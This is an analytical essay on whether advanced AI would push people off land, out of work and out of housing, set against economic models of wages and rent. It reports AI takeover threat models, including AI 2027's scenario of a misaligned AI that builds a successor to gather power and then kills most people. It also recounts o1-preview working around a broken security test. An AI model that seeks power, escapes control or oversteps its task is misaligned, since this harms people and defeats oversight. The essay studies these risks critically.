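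The last step relies on the fact that machines can operate where people cannot live, as they already do under the sea and on Mars. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, and an industry that no longer needed human workers could damage those conditions without damaging itself. People would also no longer be able to put pressure on it by refusing to work or to buy its products.

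Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, AI replaces managers first, and in another it starts with engineers. In the third, banks automate and keep up, while governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even though different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off soon catches up. The comparison explains why fixing one company might not be enough. But Critch chose the ending of all three versions, so they aren't evidence that real economies behave this way.

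### Whether owners would remain the final customers

If companies belong to people, their profits should eventually pay for things that people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, makes this the main objection to the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, their pay could fall to the cost of running them, because more compute is easy to make. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

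On this view, the end of human wages would concentrate economic power among a few owners but would not take it from everyone. Human spending would shrink as a share of the economy only if something else also happened, such as AI systems gaining the right to own property, or people letting AI systems spend and invest for them and finding that the systems serve other purposes. The critic argues that competition doesn't obviously lead to AI ownership, because a person can compete just as well by telling an AI to make as much money as possible for her.

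Under a recent legal proposal, people could own companies without controlling them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. Each company would sign its actions with a digital certificate, so that courts could trace any harm to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised companies to run out of money and compute, leaving those that pursue a consistent set of goals. They expect those goals to match the AI managers' goals, but not necessarily the owners'. The proposal relies on lawsuits and fines to make the companies behave. The human owner would still have a legal claim to the company's assets, but that claim would be worth little if the managers never paid anything out and the owner could not replace them.

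Human owners could also sustain final demand without helping most people. Alexander wondered how a few billion people could use the output of an economy spreading across the galaxy, and joked about rich customers ordering glacier water from Pluto. A few thousand owners could buy a great deal in this way while everyone else had nothing to spend. The critic's argument therefore counters the claim that all people would lose control, but it doesn't show that people who depend on wages would be secure.

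### Whether competition would defeat firms that keep people in charge

Competition could weaken owners too, if companies that pay out profits grow more slowly than companies that reinvest everything. In the steel loop, for example, suppose three companies each start with 100 robots and make their own steel and robots. The table shows how many robots each would have if ore and energy were unlimited.

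| Use of the steel in each generation | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes into robots | 300 | 2,700 | 5,904,900 |
| A third goes to people | 200 | 800 | 102,400 |
| 1,000 tonnes go to people | 200 | 1,400 | 2,952,500 |

A company that gives people a third of its steel each generation ends up with less than 2% as many robots as one that reinvests everything. If it instead gives them a fixed 1,000 tonnes each generation, it gives up just as much steel in the first generation, but it ends up half as large as its rival and falls no further behind. Keeping a stable human population alive resembles the fixed delivery because people need a limited amount of food and housing, which would soon take up a trivial share of a fast-growing economy. The early loss could still matter if the larger company used its lead to seize the remaining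 ore.

In this model, waiting for human approval slows a company's growth more than giving away output for people to consume. If a company gave nothing away but waited for its board to approve each step, so that each generation took twice as long, it would have only 24,300 robots when its fastest rival had 5.9 million. A board under this pressure might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for permission. Every board might want the others to slow down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind.

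Owners could avoid the delay by setting the company's goals in advance and leaving the rest to AI, which works if the AI reliably does what they would have wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the case for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on misalignment. It says that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent, while the danger from AI that secretly seeks power is an ordinary takeover. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a separate threat only if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years. The paper doubts that it would, since millions of AI systems could be working on the problem.

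The critic also doubts that competition would be strong enough. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. If truthful AI advisers warned these leaders that they were about to lose everything, the leaders would have good reason to make a deal. They would also meet repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking it. The critic guesses, without a calculation, that everyone losing power even though AI does what its makers intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

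Later in the same notes, the critic tries to build the best case for the opposite view and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them, and they come to believe it is acceptable for AI to spend resources on its own projects. Those who want truthful AI can still buy it, but others dismiss their warnings. Prudent investors have to use imperfect AI to keep up, and their share of the economy shrinks anyway. People lose control because they stop wanting to keep it, so a deal among a few leaders would not be enough to prevent this.

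### Whether voters could still intervene

Gradual change gives people time to react. The critic expects the problem to become easier to understand as it develops, and thinks people could use AI to help solve it. If everyone were losing out, they would all have a strong reason to act.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that one institution may be unable to rescue another. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them for revenue, which moves the danger from the economy to politics. The post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* is a co-author's personal account of how people resist this argument. A commenter on the post explained that the "shell game" is each expert assuming that a part of society outside their own field will solve the problem. An economist might count on the government,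 for instance, while a political scientist counts on the market. This is a fair warning against vague reassurance, but it does not prove that governments would fail. Another commenter asked for a step-by-step account of what a democracy with cheap AI labour would look like.

Timing may be the more serious difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers might feel richest shortly before they lose their bargaining power, and voters might see no reason to act while they still have influence. However, the model assumes that no tasks will remain for people, and it tracks wages, not political influence.

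### How to measure the process

Labour's share of income alone does not show whether people still control the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. They admit it is hard to judge how well an economy serves people without an outside standard for comparison.

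Most of these measures record who makes decisions rather than who benefits. If AI ran every company well and the profits reached every household, the figures would look alarming even though people were prospering. Tracking how much food, housing and energy an ordinary household can afford would help distinguish this case from one in which people do not benefit, especially if it were done alongside tracking the share of spending that people control.

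Forecasts cannot replace such data. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is his personal estimate, and the passage gives no model that others could use to check it.

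## The view that a misaligned AI would take the land

Ida Huddleston's family could keep their Kentucky farm by turning down $26 million because the buyer needed their consent. The bidders Barnett describes would need it too. Some researchers fear that an AI system could be powerful enough to use the farm without the family's consent, in which case neither the price nor their legal title would matter.

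People who hold this view usually have in mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. If it were misaligned, it could take the land without wanting anyone dead, as long as more land and energy helped it achieve its goal and it cared too little about people to leave them any.

### Why an AI might want land and energy

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that designs medicines could both do more with extra computers, which need metal, electricity and land.

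The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called infrastructure profusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion* defines it as converting large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for a goal that impedes humanity's long-term potential. Suppose someone gives an AI a very hard mathematical problem and sets no limit on resources. More computers would produce an answer sooner, and once the AI had one, still more computers could check it again and cut the chance of error from one in a million to one in a billion. The AI would have a reason to stop only if its goal included a limit or gave some weight to the farms and houses in the way.

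Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that even if developers built an AI that was content with few resources, they would not stop there. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its maker would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training on such problems makes AI persistent. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. During a computer-security test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found another way to start it and get the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work.

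The test supports his point about persistence, but it is weaker evidence of an unlimited demand for resources, because the testers set a task with a definite end. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a philosophical blog post, accepts a significant chance of extinction but argues that developers could aim for a superintelligence that is humble and cautious. Yudkowsky's commercial argument suggests that some company would build something more aggressive unless governments prevented it, but it doesn't show that a humble and cautious design is impossible. He favours an international treaty to stop all development of superintelligence.

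### How expansion could make the Earth unliveable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, quoted in Lawfare's review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. As Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* summarises the ending, the AI consumes the Earth's resources to power itself and wipes out organic life in the process. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

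His earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes the mechanism. Living things contain energy that an AI could use as fuel. The Sun offers far more, but the AI could use both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze even if no machine ever touched it. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against this for ever.

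The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying under the essay, expects the by-products of very rapid industrial growth to wreck the climate. He considers this a more likely and much more important cause of death than a Dyson sphere. If industry grew large enough, its waste heat alone could wreck the climate, whatever the source of its power.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how AI would cause human extinction. *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction", because a chain of plausible choices soon becomes improbable. For example, ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all happening. They are more confident about extinction itself because they think many paths lead to it.

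People reason this way about chess when they predict that a beginner will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will decide the game. They can rely on a record of many games, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Barnett co-wrote a critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is on the reading list of 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. As the critique's title suggests, if nearly every path leads to the same ending, it is hard to say what anyone could observe beforehand that would count against the theory.

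### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed public account of such a path. Scott Alexander, who invented the steel and robot companies described above, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and has two endings.

In the race ending, a committee of company and government representatives learns in late 2027 that an AI called Agent-4 may be misaligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 has strong drives to learn, to grow and to produce research. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to gather power and resources on its behalf. The loss of land then proceeds as follows:

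| Date | Land that machines occupy | How people live |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Special economic zones in the United States and China, where AI plans production and governments waive most rules | Workers who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay |
| Late 2029 | Further zones around the world, because the first are overcrowded | Most people receive a luxurious basic income |
| Early 2030 | All the zones and large parts of the ocean, then prairies and ice caps | For about three months, industry expands around the places where people live |
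| Mid-2030 | The remaining human areas | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons |
| By 2035 | The whole surface of the Earth, now covered with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders | Only genomes and brain scans remain, in storage |

For most of this period, the AI systems do not need to seize land. Governments create the first zones to speed up a military build-up, and agree to more because early investors have become trillionaires. Most of the new factories' output goes into more manufacturing capacity, much as in Alexander's steel loop. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs settle their differences by handing over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted goals of both. Consensus-1 kills people when they become an obstacle to further building.

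People would not see this coming from their household finances. In *AI 2027*, until 2030 people can afford more food, housing and energy than ever, and there are cures for most diseases. The danger comes from the AI's goals, which nobody can infer from economic statistics. The displacement in Barnett's model would at least show up as rents rising faster than incomes, and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe would show up as a declining share of spending under human control.

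The scenario's pace is hard to reconcile with some of its own figures. At the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy doubles in somewhat less than a year. Even if output doubled every six months, it would reach only about five million robots a month by early 2030, too few to fill large parts of the ocean. The scenario is therefore plausible only if growth speeds up a great deal in 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an advanced robot economy might eventually double within weeks, but they say all of this is hard to predict.

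They also describe the scenario as one of many possible futures. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. On the project's information page, they explain that they repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next" and were not aiming for a particular ending. The race ending seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending, in which people stay in control, but do not recommend it as a plan. Tabletop exercises can expose gaps in a story, but they can't establish how a superintelligence would behave.

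The dates are less firm than the title suggests. In the scenario, AI overtakes people at all tasks during 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this stage could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. They added in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, while their median estimates were somewhat later. These estimates are consistent because the most likely single year can come before the median. A later arrival would delay the events in the table without changing the reasons for them.

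### Whether an AI would spare people because it is cheap

Even Consensus-1, which wants the whole planet, would gain almost nothing by adding the Earth to everything else it could take. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky rejects this with a calculation. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sky, so an AI that let Earth's sunlight through a Dyson sphere would lose that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would have to want to. Yudkowsky's figure also assumes a gap that moves with the Earth. If the collectors left a permanent ring open along the whole orbit, the AI would lose about 4 parts in 100,000, equivalent to $7 million of Arnault's money. That is still a small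 share, but the amount of energy the AI would give up to spare people depends on how it builds the sphere.

Yudkowsky also considers whether people could keep the sunlight through trade. They would have to use it to make something that the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with the same sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if people could make better use of it. Comparative advantage does not show that trading with others is more profitable than taking their land. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them where they were, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade.

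Christiano agrees that an AI with no concern for people might kill them, but he doubts its concern would be exactly zero. He puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. Because the gain from taking people's resources is so small, even a faint preference for their survival would outweigh it, though a faint preference against their survival could be just as decisive. His argument assumes that training leaves an AI with many messy preferences, including some about the people it learned from, and that the AI acts on even the weak ones.

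Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that the result would be recognisable people living as they wish. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to human feelings about nature. Someone who loves wildlife might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked people might edit them to suit its other preferences. It might also keep them for ever in a small artificial habitat under the values of the 2020s, or decide that worms count as people and build a paradise for worms. *AI 2027* ends with a similar example, in which bioengineered creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sit in offices and approve of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would satisfy its preferences so thoroughly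 that small errors in them would have large effects on people's lives.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on the dispute in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls "pretty low-effort". He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The loss is so small because most of those resources lie in distant galaxies, and a month's delay puts very few of them out of reach. He guesses that there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives his estimate of roughly 70% that the AI would have a motive and that it would be enough.

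He names three ways in which a slight motive could fail:

- The AI is impatient, so a month's delay matters to it far more than a billionth.
- Several AIs are racing each other and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to such a minor priority, or makes a mistake.

Competition can turn a small sacrifice to spare people into a large one. If two equally large rival AIs each double their industry every month, one that pauses for a month to protect people ends up with half as much industry as the other. Christiano considers war or rivalry between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single system to win too quickly for there to be a long struggle over resources.

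Greenblatt also counts deaths during the takeover and the possibility that an AI wants to kill people. He estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader who accepted his general reasoning put the chance of an AI caring even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%, against Greenblatt's 85%. No experiment so far can show which figure is more accurate, since both concern the settled preferences of a kind of system that nobody has built.

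Both estimates include the possibility that someone else offers the AI something in return for sparing people. This could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or a party with which it never communicates. The second case is called acausal trade, in which two agents each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. It would help only if some powerful agent cared about these particular humans and the AI took such bargains seriously. The sceptical reader points out that even kind aliens might prefer to create a trillion other happy beings.

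People could survive and still lose the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or store them as computer simulations for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. People in a shelter would have escaped extinction but would be completely displaced. An AI that cared about people's survival could protect their homes only if it also cared about where and how they live.

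### When force would matter more than price

If every household owned land and a share in the AI companies, Barnett's mechanism would do little harm, because people would collect the rising rents and companies would still have human customers and shareholders to please. But people could still lose everything to a misaligned AI if it had a use for their land, cared too little about them, and could overpower both people and any other AI that defended them. Broad ownership would not protect them, because no one could enforce their property rights against such an AI.

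The market-based views apply instead when AI systems reliably obey their owners and the law. Nobody seizes anything in that case, but the owners may be few, and their demand for land and energy may raise rents beyond what everyone else can pay. The courts that would protect the Huddlestons' farm would also uphold the sale of Meadowland Village.

A misaligned AI might also buy land. If AI abilities grew slowly and no system were much stronger than the rest, buying land would be safer for the AI than fighting for it. The AI would then be another of Barnett's bidders, and landowners could sell to it or refuse. Refusing would protect them only until the AI, or a group of AIs working together, became strong enough to take the land anyway.

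## The view that people will keep paid work and a place to live

Even an AI that obeyed its owners and the law might do every job better than any person. Some economists think people would still work for pay, because each hour of human work would free a machine to do something else. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, has developed this idea in the most detail.

### Wages that match the compute people save

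Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. He uses "compute" to mean both computing power and the energy machines need, so every job, including physical work, can be done with some amount of it. It might take 5 units to replace an hour of one person's work and 500 to replace an hour of another's. He assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound over time.

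He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without ever more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. Supplementary work, which the July 2025 draft of *We Won't be Missed* called accessory work, can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without its price soaring. He suggests hospitality, crafts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

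Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Imagine that AI ran the factories and only people drove lorries. If factory output grew a hundredfold while the number of drivers stayed the same, goods would pile up at the gates, and another driver would become so valuable that companies would use compute to drive lorries. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. In the two-country example of David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist behind the theory, at least one country specialises, but a large enough country can produce both goods, and AI has the role of the large country in Restrepo's model.

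Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's output. A factory without drivers delivers nothing, however many computers it has. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, human labour simply adds to compute. If a driver's hour would take 5 units of compute to replace, hiring her for an hour is worth as much as having 5 extra units. When all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes:

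Y = A(Q + H)

Y is output, Q is the compute in machines, and H is all human labour, measured by the compute it would take to replace it. A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. The driver earns 5A an hour, which is the cost of the compute that would replace her. People in supplementary jobs that aren't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them. Companies don't automate these jobs because so many people do them that the work is already cheap.

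If all human labour equals 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, labour receives 50% of output. If machines supply 9,900, labour receives 1%, although each person's wage is unchanged. Restrepo thinks the share could fall much further. He puts a person's computing power at up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^28 for everyone alive, and cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually reach 10^54. Labour's share would then be around one part in 10^26. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in this future.

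### Wages before and after AGI

Restrepo's revised chapter, from October 2025, includes a proof that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before it. He imagines a small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, moving to a zone without AI. They could organise work there as people did before AGI and produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they could earn outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old ones.

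The proof covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose a great deal. It also compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work, whereas today's wages already reflect decades of computing.

Who loses, and how suddenly, depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, machines take over gradually, and total wages rise throughout the transition, even though some workers earn less for years at a time. If compute is plentiful and the only limit is how soon AI learns each task, changes are abrupt. Workers whose skills can't yet be automated may earn a large premium because their work is the bottleneck for everything else. As soon as AI learns the last of their tasks, their pay drops to the price of the compute that replaces them. This resembles the late wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model.

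In the basic version of the model, wages eventually stop growing. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so technology improves as compute grows. His formulas for this case imply that wages rise with technology. If compute grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, for instance, output would grow by about 30% and wages by 10%. People would earn steadily more from work, but wages would still fall towards zero as a share of total income.

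### A limit that applies only to AI

The human doctor in Noah Smith's example keeps her job because compute is limited. He writes in Noahpinion that for this to hold generally, AI must face a limit that people do not share. Chips could be such a limit, since human brains and muscles do not need them.

Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He replies that more AI also makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so there will always be better uses for it than the work people can do. He believes the value of these uses would keep rising without limit. Restrepo's basic model supports only part of this. In the model, compute always keeps some value, which puts a floor under wages, but its value per unit settles at a constant level instead of rising forever.

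Compute prices so far can support either side. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more compute. He thought the rent had risen because better AI models had given the chip more valuable uses. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, said that over the longer term, under Moore's law, the value of a computation has instead halved every 18 months, as if people were running out of uses for it.

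Smith's argument fails if producers can turn energy freely into more compute, because people need energy too. He accepts that "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to run more AI if so. But he thinks chips are too difficult to make for producers to expand compute this freely. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have not changed much. Something other than energy must therefore be making chips expensive, and taking electricity from households would not remove that obstacle.

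Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, questioned this by email in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman said that an owner who cared only about output would surely stop feeding workers and put everything into chip factories, or "fabs fabs fabs". Even if each new factory cost more than the last, the world economy could still build many of them, or keep building the previous kind. Smith agreed, and said the technology would determine whether energy could eventually be turned into compute on a large scale.

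In an invented example, a worker's food, housing and power cost $30 a day, and her work saves $40 worth of compute, so employing her makes sense while chips are scarce. Later, companies learn to use $30 worth of land and energy to produce $60 worth of compute, and they keep building until the price of compute has halved. Her work then saves only $20 worth, which is less than she needs to live on. The chip shortage protects her only while chips remain hard to make. That could be much of a working life, but Newman has the stronger argument about the long run.

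By the end of their exchange, Smith and Newman agreed that people would have plenty of work if a natural limit held AI back, and that a legal limit could do the same. People without jobs could also live on a share of the wealth. Without any of these, a large part of the population could end up destitute, though Smith said this was a danger only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman did not expect a natural limit to last.

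Smith has since emphasized the danger more than the protection. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), he repeated that comparative advantage would mean people were always paid to do something, but he asked whether they would earn enough for a decent life. He wrote that the fundamental danger was that AI would outcompete people for natural resources, not that people would become obsolete. He proposed redistributing income from AI or reserving some resources for people. Both require political decisions, as Newman pointed out in 2024.

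### When a human worker costs more than she saves

Newman's other objections apply even when chips are scarce. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, his original reply to Smith, he argued that a person may do a job worse than AI as well as more slowly. He would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubted that companies would let people drive delivery vans once AI drove more safely. If hiring a human driver saved a company $20 an hour in compute but her extra accidents cost it $25 an hour, the company would lose money even if she worked for nothing.

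Finding and instructing a worker takes time as well. For many jobs, Newman expects AI to finish the task before a customer could explain it to a person. Patel similarly said that companies might design whole production lines for AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed and added that one slow or unreliable step can delay the finished product or lower its quality. Employers might then avoid hiring people even for work in which they had a comparative advantage.

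Jobs might also change too fast for people to keep up. Smith shares this worry and imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until compute becomes more valuable elsewhere and patients need human doctors again. By then the medical schools would have withered away.

Restrepo's model leaves out these costs because it treats an hour of human work as a perfect substitute for a fixed amount of compute. Including them would lower the wages it predicts and could make some people unemployable at any wage. The effect would be largest where mistakes do serious damage or many people and machines have to work together, as in surgery or aircraft manufacturing. It would be smaller in jobs like hairdressing, where people work alone with cheap equipment and mistakes are temporary.

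### Work that people value because a person does it

The hairdresser may have another advantage because some customers want a person to cut their hair. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks that spending on such work will grow as machines make other things cheap. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, hotel staff and craftspeople, whose presence or attention is part of what the customer buys. A machine might do most of a doctor's tasks, but the job would survive if patients paid more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

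Imas bases the prediction partly on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheaper, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Workers moved into the industries that provided them. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributed more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to people becoming richer and wanting different things, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Recent spending patterns fit this account. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

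Imas also has experimental evidence that people value human work differently. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, telling some that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%. (Imas overstated this result from his essay when he said in Patel's interview that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints.) The experiment shows that people care who made a picture, but not how much they would pay for a human nurse if an excellent robot cost almost nothing. Imas also says that economists lack the data to tell which jobs are relational.

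A weak preference for human work could be enough in theory. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people whose enjoyment depends on two things, goods that machines make (K) and services that only people can provide (L):

enjoyment = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can add at most 10 points of enjoyment, and human services at most 1. But each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the supply of machine-made goods (K) keeps growing while the supply of human labour (L) does not. If L stays at 1, labour receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. When K is 10, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is nearly worthless, and they would rather pay for a human service such as a concert.

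Trammell nevertheless thinks labour's share of income will probably tend to zero. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago, who might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new goods, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. He also expects human services to compete for customers' time. Even free theatre tickets would go unused if people had something much better to do that evening. A few very rich people who always wanted more machines could also push labour's share down, because their wealth would grow faster than the wealth of people who spent their money on services. But wages could still rise. He notes that Italians earn only a small part of the world's income, but more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

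Imas accepts that labour's share may fall far below its present level, but thinks demand for human work will keep it above zero. He told Patel that this idea works only if "a human is not a horse". Customers wanted haulage and did not care whether a horse or a lorry provided it.

Restrepo doubts that human contact is irreplaceable. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when an AI could offer the skill of the world's best therapists at any hour, or refuse a sick child the best medical care because a machine provided it. In his model, human contact only raises the amount of compute needed to replace a worker, so wages in jobs that involve it have a ceiling. If Imas is right about even a few large occupations, no amount of compute could replace the people in them, and their pay could keep rising as their customers got richer.

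### What cheaper goods can and cannot do

People who earned no more than they do today could still live better if automation made most goods cheaper. Trammell said in the interview that if machines can do much of the work people do, the prices of what machines produce should fall quickly, and even modest savings would then buy a lot.

How much cheaper goods help a household depends on what it buys. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and spends $40 on food and rent and $60 on everything else. If automation cuts the cost of everything else by 90%, she can buy all the same things for $46, so her wage could fall by more than half without making her poorer. But if competition for land triples the cost of food and rent to $120, her original wage won't cover them, even if everything else is free. Cheap goods can make up for low wages only if the necessities that depend on land don't become much more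 expensive.

### What a fixed supply of land changes

Restrepo and Barnett both imagine machines that can do every job, and both assume that workers earn what they add to output. They reach different conclusions about wages because Barnett includes a fixed amount of land, while Restrepo includes no land and lets compute grow without bound. In Restrepo's model, this growth does not lower wages in the long run because production needs nothing else that is scarce. The protection Smith describes depends on a different assumption, that compute remains limited.

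Adding land to Restrepo's formula, in the way Barnett does, shows how much depends on it:

Y = A(Q + H)^0.9 W^0.1

W is land, which receives a tenth of all income in this illustration. Human labour again equals 100 units of compute. Both versions start with a wage of $90 a day. In the version with land, each person's equal share of the land rents for $10 a day.

| Compute in machines | Wage without land in the model | Wage with fixed land | Rent on one share of land | Shares of land a day's wage can rent |
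|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 | $90 | $10 | 9 |
| 100 | $90 | $84 | $19 | 4.5 |
| 9,900 | $90 | $57 | $631 | 0.09 |
| 999,900 | $90 | $36 | $39,800 | 0.0009 |

Labour's share of income falls towards zero in both versions. In the version without land, this doesn't harm workers, because each can still buy as much as before. In the version with land, by the time machines supply 9,900 units, the wage has fallen by more than a third and rent has risen 63-fold. A worker who doesn't own a place to live can then no longer afford one without help. If a shortage of chips kept machines at 100 units, as Smith hopes, a worker would lose only $6 a day, although her rent would nearly double.

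Restrepo acknowledges that people who set up a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land, and that the proof about wages then "breaks down". But he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and he notes in a footnote that wages and income from land combined would still rise. In the table's third row, someone who owns one share of land receives $57 in wages and $631 in rent, compared with $100 altogether at the start. She could also fence off her land and live as before. Her neighbour who owns no land has only the $57. Restrepo is therefore right about people as a group if they own the land, but Barnett is right about the wages of people who own none.

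The two models could also describe different periods. Land is always finite, but its price need not rise much while AI infrastructure takes little of it away from homes and farms. During that period, Restrepo's model would predict wages fairly well. Barnett's result becomes more relevant as machines multiply and start to take up land that people use.

Work that people value for its own sake could change the outcome even when the supply of land is fixed. If people always spent a tenth of all income on such work, the workers would together earn as much as the landowners, however large the economy became, and their wages would keep pace with rents. But the income would have to belong to people who wanted human company and services. If machines traded mostly with one another, rents could rise without any increase in spending on human services such as haircuts.

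## People losing homes to data centres today

People lose their homes to data centres when a landlord sells the land they live on, a utility needs it for a power line, or noise and building work make them want to leave. In most of the cases journalists reported in 2025 and 2026, the residents were still in their homes at the last report.

### Tenants whose landlord sells

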